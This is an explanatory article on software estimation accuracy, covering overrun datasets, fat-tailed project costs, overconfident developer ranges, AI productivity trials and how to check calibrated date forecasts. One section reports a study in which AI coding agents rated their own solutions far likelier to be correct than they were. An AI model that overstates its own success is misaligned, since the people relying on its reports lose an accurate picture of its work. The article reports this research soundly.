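Of 8,252 SiP tasks, 30% took longer than estimated, 37% took exactly the estimated time and 33% took less. The median task therefore matched its estimate, as it should if the estimates were P50s.

The company had to learn to give such estimates. Stephen Cullum, who ran it, recalls in *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) that its developers at first gave tight estimates because they wanted clients to like them. They then had to work exhausting hours or disappoint users who sat in the same office, so they began adding 5% to 20% to their estimates. Clients complained more during planning, but came to trust the company because it delivered what it promised. If the developers had left out the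 extra time and the work had taken just as long, the 37% of tasks that matched their estimates would have overrun too.

The company also reported every overrun at a weekly meeting and considered the task's owner to have failed, whereas finishing early was fine. Developers often made up for an overrun by working evenings or weekends. Cullum says the company never missed a release deadline, although some releases contained less than planned and some features came later in an emergency release. Clients therefore saw much more reliable dates than the task estimates alone would have produced.

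Another company's estimates were too low slightly more often than too high. *Monitoring Effort Overruns in Software Maintenance* (Pluutus, 2026) covers about 7,500 tasks from a five-year project at the IT company Netcompany. Of the completed changes that clients had requested, 53.4% exceeded their original estimates, close to the 50% expected if the estimates were accurate medians. But the client approved each estimate as a budget, so Netcompany had to absorb the overrun or ask for more money on about half of these changes.

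### Habits that don't go away

Developers like round numbers. Six values account for 54% of all SiP estimates, and many of the others fall on multiples of seven hours, the length of the company's working day. There are many estimates of five and seven hours but very few of six. Jones suggests that clients may find round numbers more believable, but the team leader at the Brazilian company thought the opposite.

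Individuals also tend to err consistently in one direction, which Jones connects with their attitude to risk. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) reports that on one CESAW project, the accuracy of inspection estimates varied more than tenfold between inspectors. At Software in Partnership, the person who most consistently estimated too high was a cautious junior developer in a first software job. Two people in sales and client management regularly estimated too low. Unlike the developers' estimates, theirs were not reviewed each week, and Cullum thinks this is why they never improved.

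The developers' estimates don't seem to have become much more accurate with practice. Jones found no gain in SiP or CESAW, even though SiP's developers compared their estimates with the results every Friday. The developers may have got faster and lowered their estimates to match, which would leave the ratio of estimated to actual time unchanged. Cullum reads the data a little differently, seeing accuracy improve during the years of heavy development and then slip once the product was in use and clients paid less attention to the estimates.

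### Asking the same person twice

Some of the error comes from the estimator rather than the work. In an experiment that Jones describes in Shape of Code's *Modelling estimate/actual including uncertainty in the estimate* (2024), seven people each estimated the same six tasks twice over three months without knowing that the tasks were repeated. On average, the second estimate differed from the first by 55%. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a manager who asks an engineer the same question two months apart may get quite different answers even if nothing has changed.

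This noise makes it harder to interpret another of Jones's findings, that developers underestimate short tasks and overestimate long ones. SiP tasks estimated at one hour took about 1.4 hours on average, and those estimated at 100 hours took 63. These averages make it look as if developers should add time to small estimates and cut large ones.

However, the same pattern would appear if developers had no such tendency. Just as the lowest of several honest bids tends to be too low, the highest of many honest estimates tend to be too high. When Jones allowed for noise of about the size found in the experiment, the pattern almost disappeared. His first formula for SiP was

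actual = 1.06 × estimate^0.87,

and the corrected one was

actual = 0.91 × estimate^1.03.

An exponent of 1 would mean that large and small estimates are off by the same proportion. The correction assumes that the SiP developers were as inconsistent as the seven people in the experiment, which nobody has checked. A manager can still use the first formula to predict the time from a single estimate, but that formula isn't good evidence that developers misjudge large tasks.

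### Estimating after building a prototype

The newest task records come from Kultrix, the Ukrainian product studio where only some people had access to a language model. They contain 4,271 tasks logged between March 2025 and October 2026, a little over half of them done with access. Jones found that people with access saved half an hour per task, which is about 9% of the average task's time. He doesn't know whether or how much they used the model, so the saving on tasks where they did use it was probably larger. Access wasn't assigned at random, and the comparison assumes that both groups did similar work.

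The estimates at Kultrix were also much closer to the recorded times than those in SiP. The studio's owner, Oleksandr Padura, told Shape of Code that this is because the client tries out a clickable prototype before anyone estimates. The team builds the prototype with a coding agent, which is now cheap to do. This process clears up misunderstandings and gives the developers some idea of the work involved.

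The explanation is plausible, since unclear requirements often cause overruns. But the developers also estimate later than they otherwise would, after doing some of the work of understanding the product. They also habitually log a full eight-hour day, which could produce close matches if they estimate in whole days. Comparing tasks with and without a prototype would help settle the question, but the published analysis doesn't do so.

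### Hours are not dates

These figures all measure hours of work, but a team can estimate the hours well and still get the date badly wrong. William Nichols, who compiled the CESAW data, says people normally spent only 10 to 20 hours a week on the tasks they tracked. The rest of their time went to meetings, support and other work. He found only a weak correlation between the hours a task needed and the calendar time it took.

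Among the SEA projects that needed the same number of person-hours, the number of days from first task to last varied by about a factor of ten, and the number of people involved varied as much. To forecast a date, a team therefore has to predict how much work there is, how many people will do it, and how much of their week they will spend on it.

### Whole projects and the Standish figures

The most famous statistics on software projects come from the Standish Group, an American research firm. Its 1994 Chaos report classed 16% of projects as successful, 53% as "challenged" and 31% as failures (cited in Eveleens, 2009, *The rise and fall of the Chaos report figures*). According to InfoQ, the average cost overrun Standish reported then fell from 189% to 142% in two years, while the share of failures rose to 40%. Standish was concerned about these shifts and held back its 1996 survey while it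 investigated them.

*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) criticises the definitions behind Standish's figures. Standish counts a project as successful if it delivers the planned features within the original forecasts of time and cost. A project passes this test easily if its forecasts are far too high. A company that starts promising P90s instead of P50s will raise its success rate from 50% to 90%, though it delivers nothing sooner and its forecasts are no better.

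A manager trying to improve the success rate therefore has a reason to pad estimates, which Eveleens and Verhoef say perverts good estimation practice. They also call the averages meaningless because they combine forecasts from organisations with different and unknown biases. When they applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects (by coincidence, the same number as in SEA), the results didn't at all reflect what had happened in those projects.

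Other studies report much smaller overruns. The table gives the averages from several of those listed in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022). The public-sector row comes from *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013), and the last row comes from *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006).

| Projects | Average schedule overrun | Average effort overrun |
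| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 systems in 23 organisations | 22% | 36% |
| 32 business applications in 5 organisations | 22% | 25% |
| 89 internal applications at 89 companies | 23% | 16% |
| 42 projects: those using flexible methods | 10% | 9% |
| 42 projects: those planned in sequence | 15% | 29% |
| 1,355 public-sector IT projects | 24% | not given |
| 106 projects at Landmark Graphics | about 100% | not given |

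Apart from Landmark, a software company in Houston, the schedule overruns are between 10% and 24%, similar to the median effort overrun of about 20% that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found for projects of at least 100 hours. Some of the "estimates" behind the averages were probably budgets or targets, which is the weakness that Eveleens and Verhoef point out.

Averages are also a poor guide to any one project. Among the 89 internal applications, the average schedule overrun was 23%, but the standard deviation was 59 percentage points.

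### Why the errors don't cancel

Nichols coached his teams not to worry about individual task estimates, because high and low errors would balance out over a project. To see how well this should work, suppose a project consists of 100 equal tasks, done one after another, each estimated at its median. Suppose also that the actual times follow a lognormal distribution in which 68% of tasks fall within a factor of two of the estimate, so the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.69.

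The average task then takes e^(0.69²/2), or about 1.27, times its median, so the project should overrun by about 27%. This is close to the averages in the table, though that may be a coincidence. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about 10% of the estimate, so roughly 19 projects in 20 would overrun by between 7% and 47%, and almost none would finish early.

The effort overrun for the 89 internal applications had a standard deviation of 51 percentage points, about five times what this calculation gives. Something must be affecting many tasks at once, such as a change in requirements, a slow supplier or an estimator who is always optimistic. The estimates may also have left out whole tasks, and averaging doesn't correct for those omissions.

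Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that dependencies between parts of a system cause the worst overruns, because a problem in one part creates problems in others. They simulated a project with 300 components, half with no dependencies and two with a great many. In each of 5,000 runs, one randomly chosen component overran and passed the overrun on to everything connected to it. The damage was small in most runs but disastrous in a few, much as in real projects. The simulation shows that dependencies could explain the worst overruns, but the researchers did not test this explanation on real projects.

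### Projects in the long tail

The same team collected estimated and actual costs for 4,677 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, many of them run by the US government. The median project cost exactly what was budgeted, but the average project cost 1.8 times its budget. The most extreme overrun was on a small job to customise a workflow, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

Of the projects, 40% went over budget, which is surprisingly few because the budgets were typically "most likely" figures with a contingency of no more than 15%. On the ten-week curve, a project has a 69% chance of exceeding its most likely value. Hidden padding and dropped features may account for some of the difference. The projects in the sample may also have gone better than average, since only 29 of the 367 firms approached supplied data and cancelled projects are missing.

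Even so, 495 projects, or 10.6%, cost more than twice their estimates, so the P90 for cost was just over double the budget. The original article's figure of 26.5% is easy to misread. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) explains that it is a percentage of only the projects that went over budget.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that these large overruns follow a power law rather than a lognormal distribution. In a power law, the chance of exceeding a value x is

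P(X > x) = P(X > x₀) × (x/x₀)^−(α − 1),

where x₀ is the point at which the tail begins and α sets how quickly it thins out. Each time x doubles, the remaining chance falls by the same proportion. They found an α of 2.3 for cost, which means that each doubling leaves 2^−1.3, or 41%, of the projects. Of those that cost more than twice the estimate, about 41% cost more than four times as much, and about 41% of those cost more than eight times as much. In a lognormal tail, each doubling removes a larger share than the one before, so extreme results soon become extremely rare.

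Schedule overruns have a thinner tail than cost overruns. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* that one IT project in six was a "black swan". These projects overran their costs by 200% on average and their schedules by almost 70%. In the 2022 data, α for schedule overruns was 3.3 across 962 projects.

To see what this means for a delivery date, take the ten-week example and replace everything beyond its P90 with a power law that has this α:

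| | Lognormal tail | Power-law tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P90 | 19.0 weeks | 19.0 weeks |
| P95 | 22.8 weeks | 25.7 weeks |
| P99 | 32.0 weeks | 51.7 weeks |
| Average duration of projects that miss the P90 | 24.6 weeks | 33.6 weeks |

The P90 is the same in both columns, so a team could give a well-calibrated P90 without knowing which kind of tail it faces. But a manager also needs to know how late a project is likely to be in the one case in ten when it misses that date. On average, it will finish between five and six weeks after the P90 date with a lognormal tail, and almost fifteen weeks after it with a power-law tail. The difference matters a lot to a company that has to pay a penalty for each week of delay, or that will run out of money in week 30.

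The evidence for a power law is much stronger for costs than for dates. The researchers compared the two curves directly for costs, and the power law fitted clearly better. For schedules, the test they describe shows only that the data are consistent with a power law. Little's 106 projects fitted a lognormal, as did the activity times that Trietsch and colleagues studied, though a sample of 106 would contain few extreme projects. A lognormal is therefore still reasonable for calculating a P80 or P90 date, but risky for estimating how late a project could be in the worst case.

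### Does the uncertainty shrink as work goes on?

Many managers expect estimates to improve as a project proceeds. The usual illustration is the "cone of uncertainty", a chart based on one Barry Boehm published in 1981. When a project is only an idea, the true figure may be anywhere from a quarter of the estimate to four times the estimate. The range narrows as the team settles the requirements and design.

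Boehm determined these ranges "subjectively" and meant them to hold 80% of the time, according to a footnote of his quoted in Leanpub's *The Cone of Uncertainty*. He and his colleagues later compared the model with data from real projects, including some for the US Air Force. McConnell (2023), who made the cone popular, describes it in *Cone of Uncertainty* as the best case and doesn't claim that every project follows it.

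Little checked the cone of uncertainty against projects at Landmark, where the worst took between six and seven times as long as estimated. The range of error, measured as the ratio of actual to estimated time, stayed nearly the same throughout a project instead of narrowing like the cone. In the talk *The Uncertainty Surrounding the Cone of Uncertainty*, Little uses the data to question common interpretations of the chart.

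A finishing date can become more certain as less work remains, even if this ratio never improves and the team gets no better at estimating. In the ten-week example, the two-in-three range of 6.1 to 16.5 weeks is more than ten weeks wide. With two weeks of work left and the same proportional uncertainty, the range is 1.2 to 3.3 weeks, about two weeks wide.

The forecast improves only if someone updates it. At Netcompany, Pluutus found that 46.8% of changes to an estimate came after the task had used up all the time in the previous estimate, when the client could already see the overrun.

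## How often do software professionals' ranges hold?

Software developers' ranges are usually too narrow. When developers say they are 90% sure of a range, it typically contains the actual effort only 60% to 70% of the time, and in some studies less than half the time. Nearly all of this research measures hours of work rather than dates, and most of it comes from one group in Norway. A range wide enough to contain the result reduces the harm from a badly wrong estimate, because a manager who hears "ten weeks, but possibly nineteen" can plan for nineteen.

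### Students who were 98% sure

In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, Connolly and Dean (1997) ran two experiments in which advanced programming students estimated how long they would take to write programs that each took less than a week. With ranges at 98% confidence, about two results in 100 should have fallen outside, but almost half did. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken (2004) put the share of results inside the ranges in the same experiments slightly higher, at about 60%.

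Some of the students' estimates were too low and others too high, but the ranges were much too narrow either way. Because optimism puts a range in the wrong place and overconfidence makes it too narrow, correcting one doesn't necessarily correct the other.

Splitting the work into subtasks, rewording the questions or training the students in estimation made no difference to the width of the ranges. A procedure that got the students to think of generous upper and lower limits raised the hit rate to about 70%, which still left around 15 times as many misses as there should have been.

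### Real projects, and the missing records

Students doing short exercises may not be typical, so Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken looked for real projects. They examined more than 100 at six development organisations. About 30% had a minimum and a maximum for each activity, but only three of these had actual hours logged under the same headings, and even for those the researchers had to split and combine some entries. Nobody could easily have checked whether the ranges held on the other projects.

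The three projects took roughly 400, 500 and 1,800 hours. Developers gave ranges for their own tasks, and the project leader adjusted any that looked unrealistic. The researchers compared these projects with 13 student projects, each done by three to five people over about three months.

| | Three industrial projects | 13 student projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activities with a range | 49 | 195 |
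| Confidence asked for | "Very unlikely" to fall outside | 90% |
| Hit rate | 21%, 33% and 44% | 62% on average |
| Average width of range, divided by the estimate | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The professionals had not put a percentage on their ranges, but missing about two times in three is too often for any sensible reading of "very unlikely". The students probably did better because their ranges were about twice as wide. Their course had taught them about overconfidence, and nobody expected them to know exactly how long the work would take.

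All three industrial projects came within 15% of their total estimates, partly because activities that finished early offset others that ran over. A manager who looked only at the totals would have noticed little wrong. The ranges for single activities matter more when another team is waiting for one of those activities to finish.

Wide ranges were also no more likely to hold than narrow ones, so a manager couldn't use the width to find the risky activities. Widening every range by the same factor would raise the hit rate, but Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that a project would accept the result. On one of the three projects, the average range would have had to grow from 0.35 to about 3 times the estimate to reach a 90% hit rate. For an activity estimated at 40 hours, the range would grow from 14 to about 120 hours wide.

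Three projects are a very small sample, and they were the ones with usable records. Companies that keep such records may be better at estimating than most, but the data can't confirm this.

### Twenty professionals and one project

Jørgensen and colleagues then paid 20 professionals at an e-commerce software company to estimate a project that the company had already finished but none of them knew. The project was originally estimated at 1,240 hours and took about 2,400. Each person gave a most likely figure and a 90% range, then worked in a team of four to agree on a shared answer. Every team had a software developer, a project manager, a user interaction designer and an engagement manager, who handles contracts and customers.

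Only two of the 20 individual ranges included the 2,400 hours the project took. Both came from engagement managers, who knew less about programming than the developers did. None of the five developers gave a maximum above 1,200 hours, half the actual total.

The researchers suggest that the developers' technical knowledge made their estimates worse. The developers broke the project into detailed parts and probably left some out, whereas someone who compares a whole project with earlier ones includes the forgotten work automatically. Kahneman and Lovallo called these two approaches the inside view and the outside view.

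Two of the five team ranges held, a better result than the individuals'. The teams' ranges were no wider in proportion, but their most likely figures were higher, averaging 1,548 hours compared with the individuals' 1,088. Buehler's student groups became more optimistic when they predicted together, so discussion doesn't always help. It may have helped here because people in different jobs remembered different parts of the work.

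These hit rates are weaker evidence of poor calibration than they appear, because all 25 ranges were for the same project and so are closer to one test than to 25. If the project was unusually difficult, even well-calibrated estimators could all have missed. Its leader remembered no exceptional problems, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Does anyone hear the percentage?

In interviews, some participants described their minimum and maximum as absolute limits, while others called them "almost certain". Jørgensen and colleagues therefore tested whether the requested confidence affects the range at all. They asked 105 computer science students to estimate the same programming task, and randomly varied only the confidence level. If 0.8 was the right width for 50% confidence and the possible outcomes followed a bell curve, the other groups should have given much wider ranges:

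| Confidence asked for | Median width given | Width needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 3.1 |

The students who had to be 99% sure gave slightly narrower ranges than those who had to be only 50% sure, when their ranges should have been much wider. On the ten-week curve, the 50% range runs from 7.1 to 14 weeks and the 99% range from 2.8 to 36 weeks.

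Professionals also gave similar ranges when asked for different confidence levels. Jørgensen (2014), in *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, paid 62 developers their normal fees to estimate a system that recommends running shoes. Half were asked for an 80% range and half for a 98% range, with each level explained as a frequency, such as 98 out of 100 similar situations. The median range was 112 to 176 hours in the 80% group and 110 to 210 hours in the 98% group. Relative to the estimates, the median widths were 0.40 and 0.44, a difference that could easily be chance. Records of actual estimation errors from two sets of software work implied that the 98% ranges should have been about two and a half times as wide.

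A manager therefore can't get a safer range just by asking for 98% confidence instead of 80%. Formal planning methods such as PERT calculate the risk for a whole project from the minimum and maximum estimates for each activity, so they also depend on those ranges matching a known percentage.

Jørgensen proposes that people ignore the confidence level, and that this explains narrow ranges better than overconfidence does. But ignoring the percentage doesn't explain why the ranges are too narrow instead of too wide, so something else must set their width. People might also notice the percentage if they had to give two ranges for the same job. Jørgensen and colleagues think most developers would then make the 99% range wider.

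### Why a narrow range looks better

One developer told Jørgensen and colleagues that he avoided wide ranges because "this will be interpreted as a total lack of competence". To test this, they gave two invented cases to 37 software professionals on an estimation course, all with some experience of managing projects. Each case showed two developers' estimates for the same five tasks and the hours the tasks actually took.

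In the first case, both developers said they were 90% sure. One gave narrow ranges, three of which held, and the other gave wide ranges, four of which held. For example, for a task that took 15 hours, the narrow range was 8 to 15 hours and the wide one was 5 to 30. Of the 37 participants, 35 preferred the developer with the narrow ranges, and 29 thought this developer knew more about how to do the tasks.

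That preference is partly reasonable, since a narrower range is more useful for planning if it holds. Five tasks also give little evidence of anyone's calibration. Someone whose 90% ranges hold 90% of the time in the long run will still miss two or more out of five about 8% of the time.

This excuse doesn't apply to the second case, in which the two developers gave identical ranges and three out of five held for each. They differed only in their stated confidence, with one claiming to be 90% sure and the other 60%, which was correct. Of the 37 participants, 15 preferred the overconfident developer and 14 the accurate one. Yet 23 recognised that the accurate developer knew more about the uncertainty, including 11 of the 15 who preferred the overconfident one.

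So false precision helped the developer considerably in the first case and did almost no harm in the second, even though the participants could see every miss. Managers at most companies wouldn't see the misses, because so few projects log their hours in a way that lets anyone check. This gives developers a reason to narrow their ranges. As another example of Goodhart's law, the width of a range becomes a less reliable measure of uncertainty when managers treat it as a measure of skill. The cases were invented, though, and a manager who had to bear the consequences of a missed deadline might choose differently.

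### Does feedback help?

Weather forecasters, expert bridge players and people who bet on horse races are among the few groups that researchers have found to avoid overconfidence. All of them make many similar predictions and soon find out whether they were right. Software developers might also improve if they got such quick and frequent feedback on their estimates.

There is some evidence that software professionals' ranges hold more often when they get feedback. *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates* (Jørgensen and Moløkken, 2004) describes an experiment in which 12 professionals gave 90% ranges for 30 completed maintenance tasks and learned after each one how long it had taken. Their ranges included the actual figure 64% of the time on the first ten tasks, 70% on the next ten and 81% on the last ten. Even on the last ten, they missed almost twice as often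 as they should have with 90% ranges.

In *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, Gruschke and Jørgensen had developers carry out the tasks they estimated. Five skilled students each completed 14 to 18 small Java tasks over five days, and ten professional consultants each made five changes to the same web system. Before each task, the developer estimated the most likely effort. The researchers then set three ranges around that estimate, and the developer said how likely each range was to contain the actual effort. As soon as the program passed its tests, the developer could compare the estimate with the actual time.

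Each cell in this table gives the developers' average confidence, followed by the share of ranges that held:

| Range, as a share of the estimate | Students, first five tasks | Students, last five tasks | Professionals, first three tasks | Professionals, last two tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% to 110% | 50% / 16% | 43% / 8% | 56% / 7% | 62% / 35% |
| 60% to 150% | 82% / 68% | 80% / 64% | 80% / 50% | 81% / 70% |
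| 50% to 200% | 96% / 92% | 96% / 88% | 94% / 60% | 91% / 80% |

These developers had to state a probability, so they couldn't ignore it as the shoe-system estimators apparently did. Most were still overconfident, which suggests that ignoring the confidence level doesn't fully explain overconfidence. But the students judged the widest range fairly well, and judging a range someone else has set may be easier than choosing a wide one.

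The students as a group learned nothing from the feedback. The professionals appear to have improved, but their confidence hardly changed. As they came to know the system, their average error fell from 74% to 28%, so more of the results fell inside their ranges. Over five tasks, one consultant went from 60% to 85% confident that his next result would be within 10% of his estimate, although none of the five was.

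Interviews with the students suggest why feedback had so little effect. If a task finished five minutes outside a range, they usually counted it as a hit. They often dismissed very large overruns as exceptions they couldn't learn from. Someone who does both can miss repeatedly and still believe their ranges are holding.

Developers were also poor at judging which of their estimates were risky. Developers who were more confident about a task were often no more accurate on it, and were sometimes less accurate. One reason may be that they reacted too strongly to the task they had just finished. After an unusually accurate estimate, they became confident about the next one, which was likely to be worse because such accurate estimates are rare.

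### What the improvers did differently

Gruschke and Jørgensen judged that three of the five students improved, but perhaps only one of the ten professionals. Those who improved tended to use their past results explicitly. One student tracked how often his ranges had held and adjusted his confidence to match. Others recalled one or two similar tasks and considered how wrong those estimates had been. Most of the developers who didn't improve relied on what felt right.

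The professional who improved lowered his confidence in the widest range from 90% on the first task to 70% on the last, and said he had become "more humble" about his estimates. He may have been underconfident in the narrowest range. He gave it a 5% to 20% chance on each task, and it held in two of the five.

The students' assessments would have improved on average if they had used the share of past ranges that held as their confidence in the next one. This would not have helped the professionals, who had fewer past results to go on and were getting better at estimating as they worked.

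The link between explicit methods and improvement is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With five tasks, one extra hit raises a developer's hit rate by 20 percentage points. The researchers also inferred each developer's method partly from whether the developer's confidence fell after large errors, which is close to what they counted as learning. To reduce this problem, one researcher classified the methods without seeing how well the developers had done. Their review of about 400 studies of overconfidence across fields also found that feedback seldom helps people who rely on intuition.

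People can remember past estimation errors and still ignore them when setting a range. In an experiment by Jørgensen and Moløkken, 19 teams at a Norwegian company estimated the effort for a web system and gave a range they were "almost sure" would include the actual effort. Nine of the teams first had to recall how far similar projects had missed their estimates. On average, they said that 34% had overrun by more than 50%. Yet they set their maximum at an average of only 46% above the estimate, about the same as the ten teams that weren't asked to recall past errors. One team recalled that 45% of similar projects had taken more than twice the estimated effort, but set its maximum at 20% above the estimate.

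The teams did use past results to set their minimum. Few of the projects they recalled had finished well under the estimate, so they set the minimum at 88% of the estimate, compared with 71% for the other teams. Thinking about past errors therefore made their ranges narrower.

### Misjudging work already done

Developers in METR's 2025 trial of AI tools forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, when it had added 19% (with a margin of error from 2% to 39%). People can therefore finish a piece of work and still misjudge what made it faster or slower. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with 34 economists expecting AI to save 39% of the time and 54 machine learning specialists expecting 38%. The trial didn't collect ranges, so it has no hit rate.

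The developers knew how long each task had taken either with AI or without it, but never both, so experience alone couldn't correct their belief about AI.

They were much better at judging which tasks would take longer. Becker and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between forecast and actual times for tasks done with AI, and 0.59 for tasks done without it. But a correlation doesn't measure calibration, because a developer who always guessed half the true time would still have a correlation of 1.

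The slowdown finding no longer describes current tools. The follow-up with newer tools suggested a speed-up, but its margins of error ran from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for new recruits. METR calls these results very weak evidence of the size of the change. Besides holding back tasks, some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to record. One never finished any of the tasks he had to do without AI.

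METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This is a large gain, but the pilot compared two AI models rather than work with and without AI.

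None of this shows whether developers have become better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they create with AI, which can differ from the time AI saves if they now choose different tasks. The workers can't observe how much value they would create without AI, so their answers are still beliefs, like the estimates that were wrong in 2025.

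### Coding agents are overconfident too

A team that gives work to an AI coding agent may also ask it how likely the work is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 programming tasks with three models, all of which have newer successors. A second agent running on the same model reviewed each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct:

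| Model | Average estimated chance of success | Actual success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs made its estimates more realistic. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, this lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, and adjusting the original estimates to fit the actual results worked better. Neither method made it easier to tell which of that model's solutions would fail.

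## What would a calibrated date estimate look like, and how could anyone check it?

A calibrated date estimate gives one or more calendar dates, the probability that the work will be complete by each date, and an exact description of that work. When each date arrives, anyone can mark it as met or missed. A few dozen of these results are enough to show when a forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong.

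### A forecast for the ten-week job

Suppose two developers start the ten-week job on Monday 4 January 2027. Their forecast might look like this (the product is invented, and the dates come from the lognormal curve):

| Item | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Work covered | Customers can export invoices as PDF and CSV files. "Done" means live for all accounts. |
| P50 | 15 March 2027 |
| P80 | 20 April 2027 |
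| P90 | 17 May 2027 |
| Assumptions | Both developers stay on the job full-time. The finance team approves the invoice layout by 1 February. |
| What would move the dates | Later: customers also need Excel files. Earlier: the first release can leave out PDF. |
| Next revision | 1 February, or sooner if an assumption fails |

The definition of "done" matters because a team may merge the code in March and release it in April. The marketing department needs the revision date so it knows when to check the forecast again before paying for anything. The forecast changes as time passes, even if the developers learn nothing new. If they are still working on 15 March, the same curve gives a new P50 of 12 April and a new P80 of 17 May, which was the old P90.

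"Ten weeks" gives a manager much less information because it has no probability attached, so finishing in eleven weeks is neither a hit nor a miss. "Five to nineteen weeks" also lacks a probability. "Ten weeks plus or minus two" is less careful than it sounds, because on this curve the work has only a 31% chance of taking between eight and twelve weeks, and a 36% chance of taking longer than twelve.

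Entropic Thoughts' *Verifiable Software Development Estimations* recommends attaching a probability to a calendar date, but says one date may not be enough. A developer might be 90% sure of finishing each of two tasks within two months, even though the familiar one could vary by a couple of weeks and the completely foreign one could take anything from one week to six months. The P90 is the same for both, so a manager needs a second date to tell them apart. Few organisations have a place to record one, so Entropic Thoughts suggests giving them the later date and privately keeping the range.

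Some teams already use a simple version of this format. In Kanban, a method of managing work as a steady flow of items, it is called a service level expectation. The standard example, quoted in *The Kanban Pocket Guide*, is "85% of work items will be finished in eight days or less". According to *Kanban Service Level Expectations and how to use them in Scrum* (2018), this is an expectation, not a promise. Because the same forecast applies to every item, it doesn't help anyone identify the item that will take a month.

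A forecast also has to reach the people who ask for it. In Surfing Complexity's *Estimating confidence intervals, part 6*, an engineer describes recording a daily 90% range for the work remaining on a feature. When people in meetings asked how long the feature would take, the engineer gave optimistic, offhand answers instead of looking up the range.

### How many forecasts a check needs

A single late finish can't show that these probabilities were wrong, but a record of many forecasts can. If a forecaster gives 20 dates at 80% and is calibrated, 16 should hold on average. If the jobs are independent, the chance that exactly k hold is

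C(20, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(20 − k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k jobs from 20. Adding this up from k = 0 to k = 12 gives 3.2%. A forecaster with 12 or fewer hits has therefore either been unlucky or isn't calibrated, and the second is usually the better bet.

A team that ships four times a year needs five years to collect 20 release dates. The table shows what it could learn in the meantime. In each row, a calibrated team has about a 3% chance of failing the test.

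| P80 dates | Years at four a year | Team fails if this many hold | Chance of failing if dates really hold 80% of the time | If 70% | If 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 1 or fewer | 3% | 8% | 31% |
| 20 | 5 | 12 or fewer | 3% | 23% | 87% |
| 100 | 25 | 72 or fewer | 3% | 70% | Over 99% |

Five years of releases will probably be enough to tell that a team's P80s are really P50s, but usually not enough to tell that they are really P70s. Half the developers may also have left by then. A perfect first year means little too, since a calibrated team has only a 41% chance of meeting all four dates.

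A practical way to get more results to check is to forecast smaller pieces of work as well. A team that gives a P80 for every feature might collect 20 results in a few months, but these mainly test its forecasts for features. Small tasks and large projects go wrong in different ways, so good calibration on two-day tasks is weak evidence about a date six months away. A company could also pool releases from ten teams to get 40 results a year, but this would test forecasting across the company, not by any one team.

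Extra forecasts add little evidence of calibration if they share the same mistake. On one feature, the engineer at Surfing Complexity found that the daily 90% ranges were right only 60% of the time. All the misses came in the first four days, when the engineer had badly underestimated the work, so they count as closer to one miss than to four. The P50, P80 and P90 for a single job are not independent either, nor are the dates of several projects waiting for the same supplier.

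### Measuring five forecasts two ways

Hit rates don't distinguish a forecaster who knows the jobs from one who only knows the average. Suppose two engineers, Ruth and Owen, forecast the same five jobs. Ruth studies each job and gives it a separate lognormal curve, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale. Owen knows that jobs at the company typically take about ten weeks, and gives every job the same curve, with a median of ten weeks. His P10 is 5.3 weeks, his P80 is 15.2 and his P90 is 19.0.

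| Job | Ruth's P10 | Ruth's P50 | Ruth's P80 | Ruth's P90 | Weeks taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.4 | 5 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 6 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 8 | 10.3 | 11.8 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 10 | 12.9 | 14.7 | 11 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 12 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 14 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 16 | 20.6 | 23.5 | 24 |

Four of Ruth's five 80% ranges (P10 to P90) held, and so did four of Owen's. The other measures separate them:

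| Measure | Ruth | Owen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate of the 80% ranges | 80% | 80% |
| Relative width of the ranges | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| Jobs finished by the P50 | 20% | 40% |
| Jobs finished by the P80 | 80% | 80% |
| Jobs finished by the P90 | 80% | 80% |
| Average pinball loss at the P80 | 0.8 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| Average continuous ranked probability score | 1.7 weeks | 3.6 weeks |

Relative width is the width of a range divided by its midpoint. A company can use it to compare ranges for large and small jobs. Jørgensen used this definition in 2019, but some earlier studies divided by the estimate instead. Ruth's ranges are about a third narrower.

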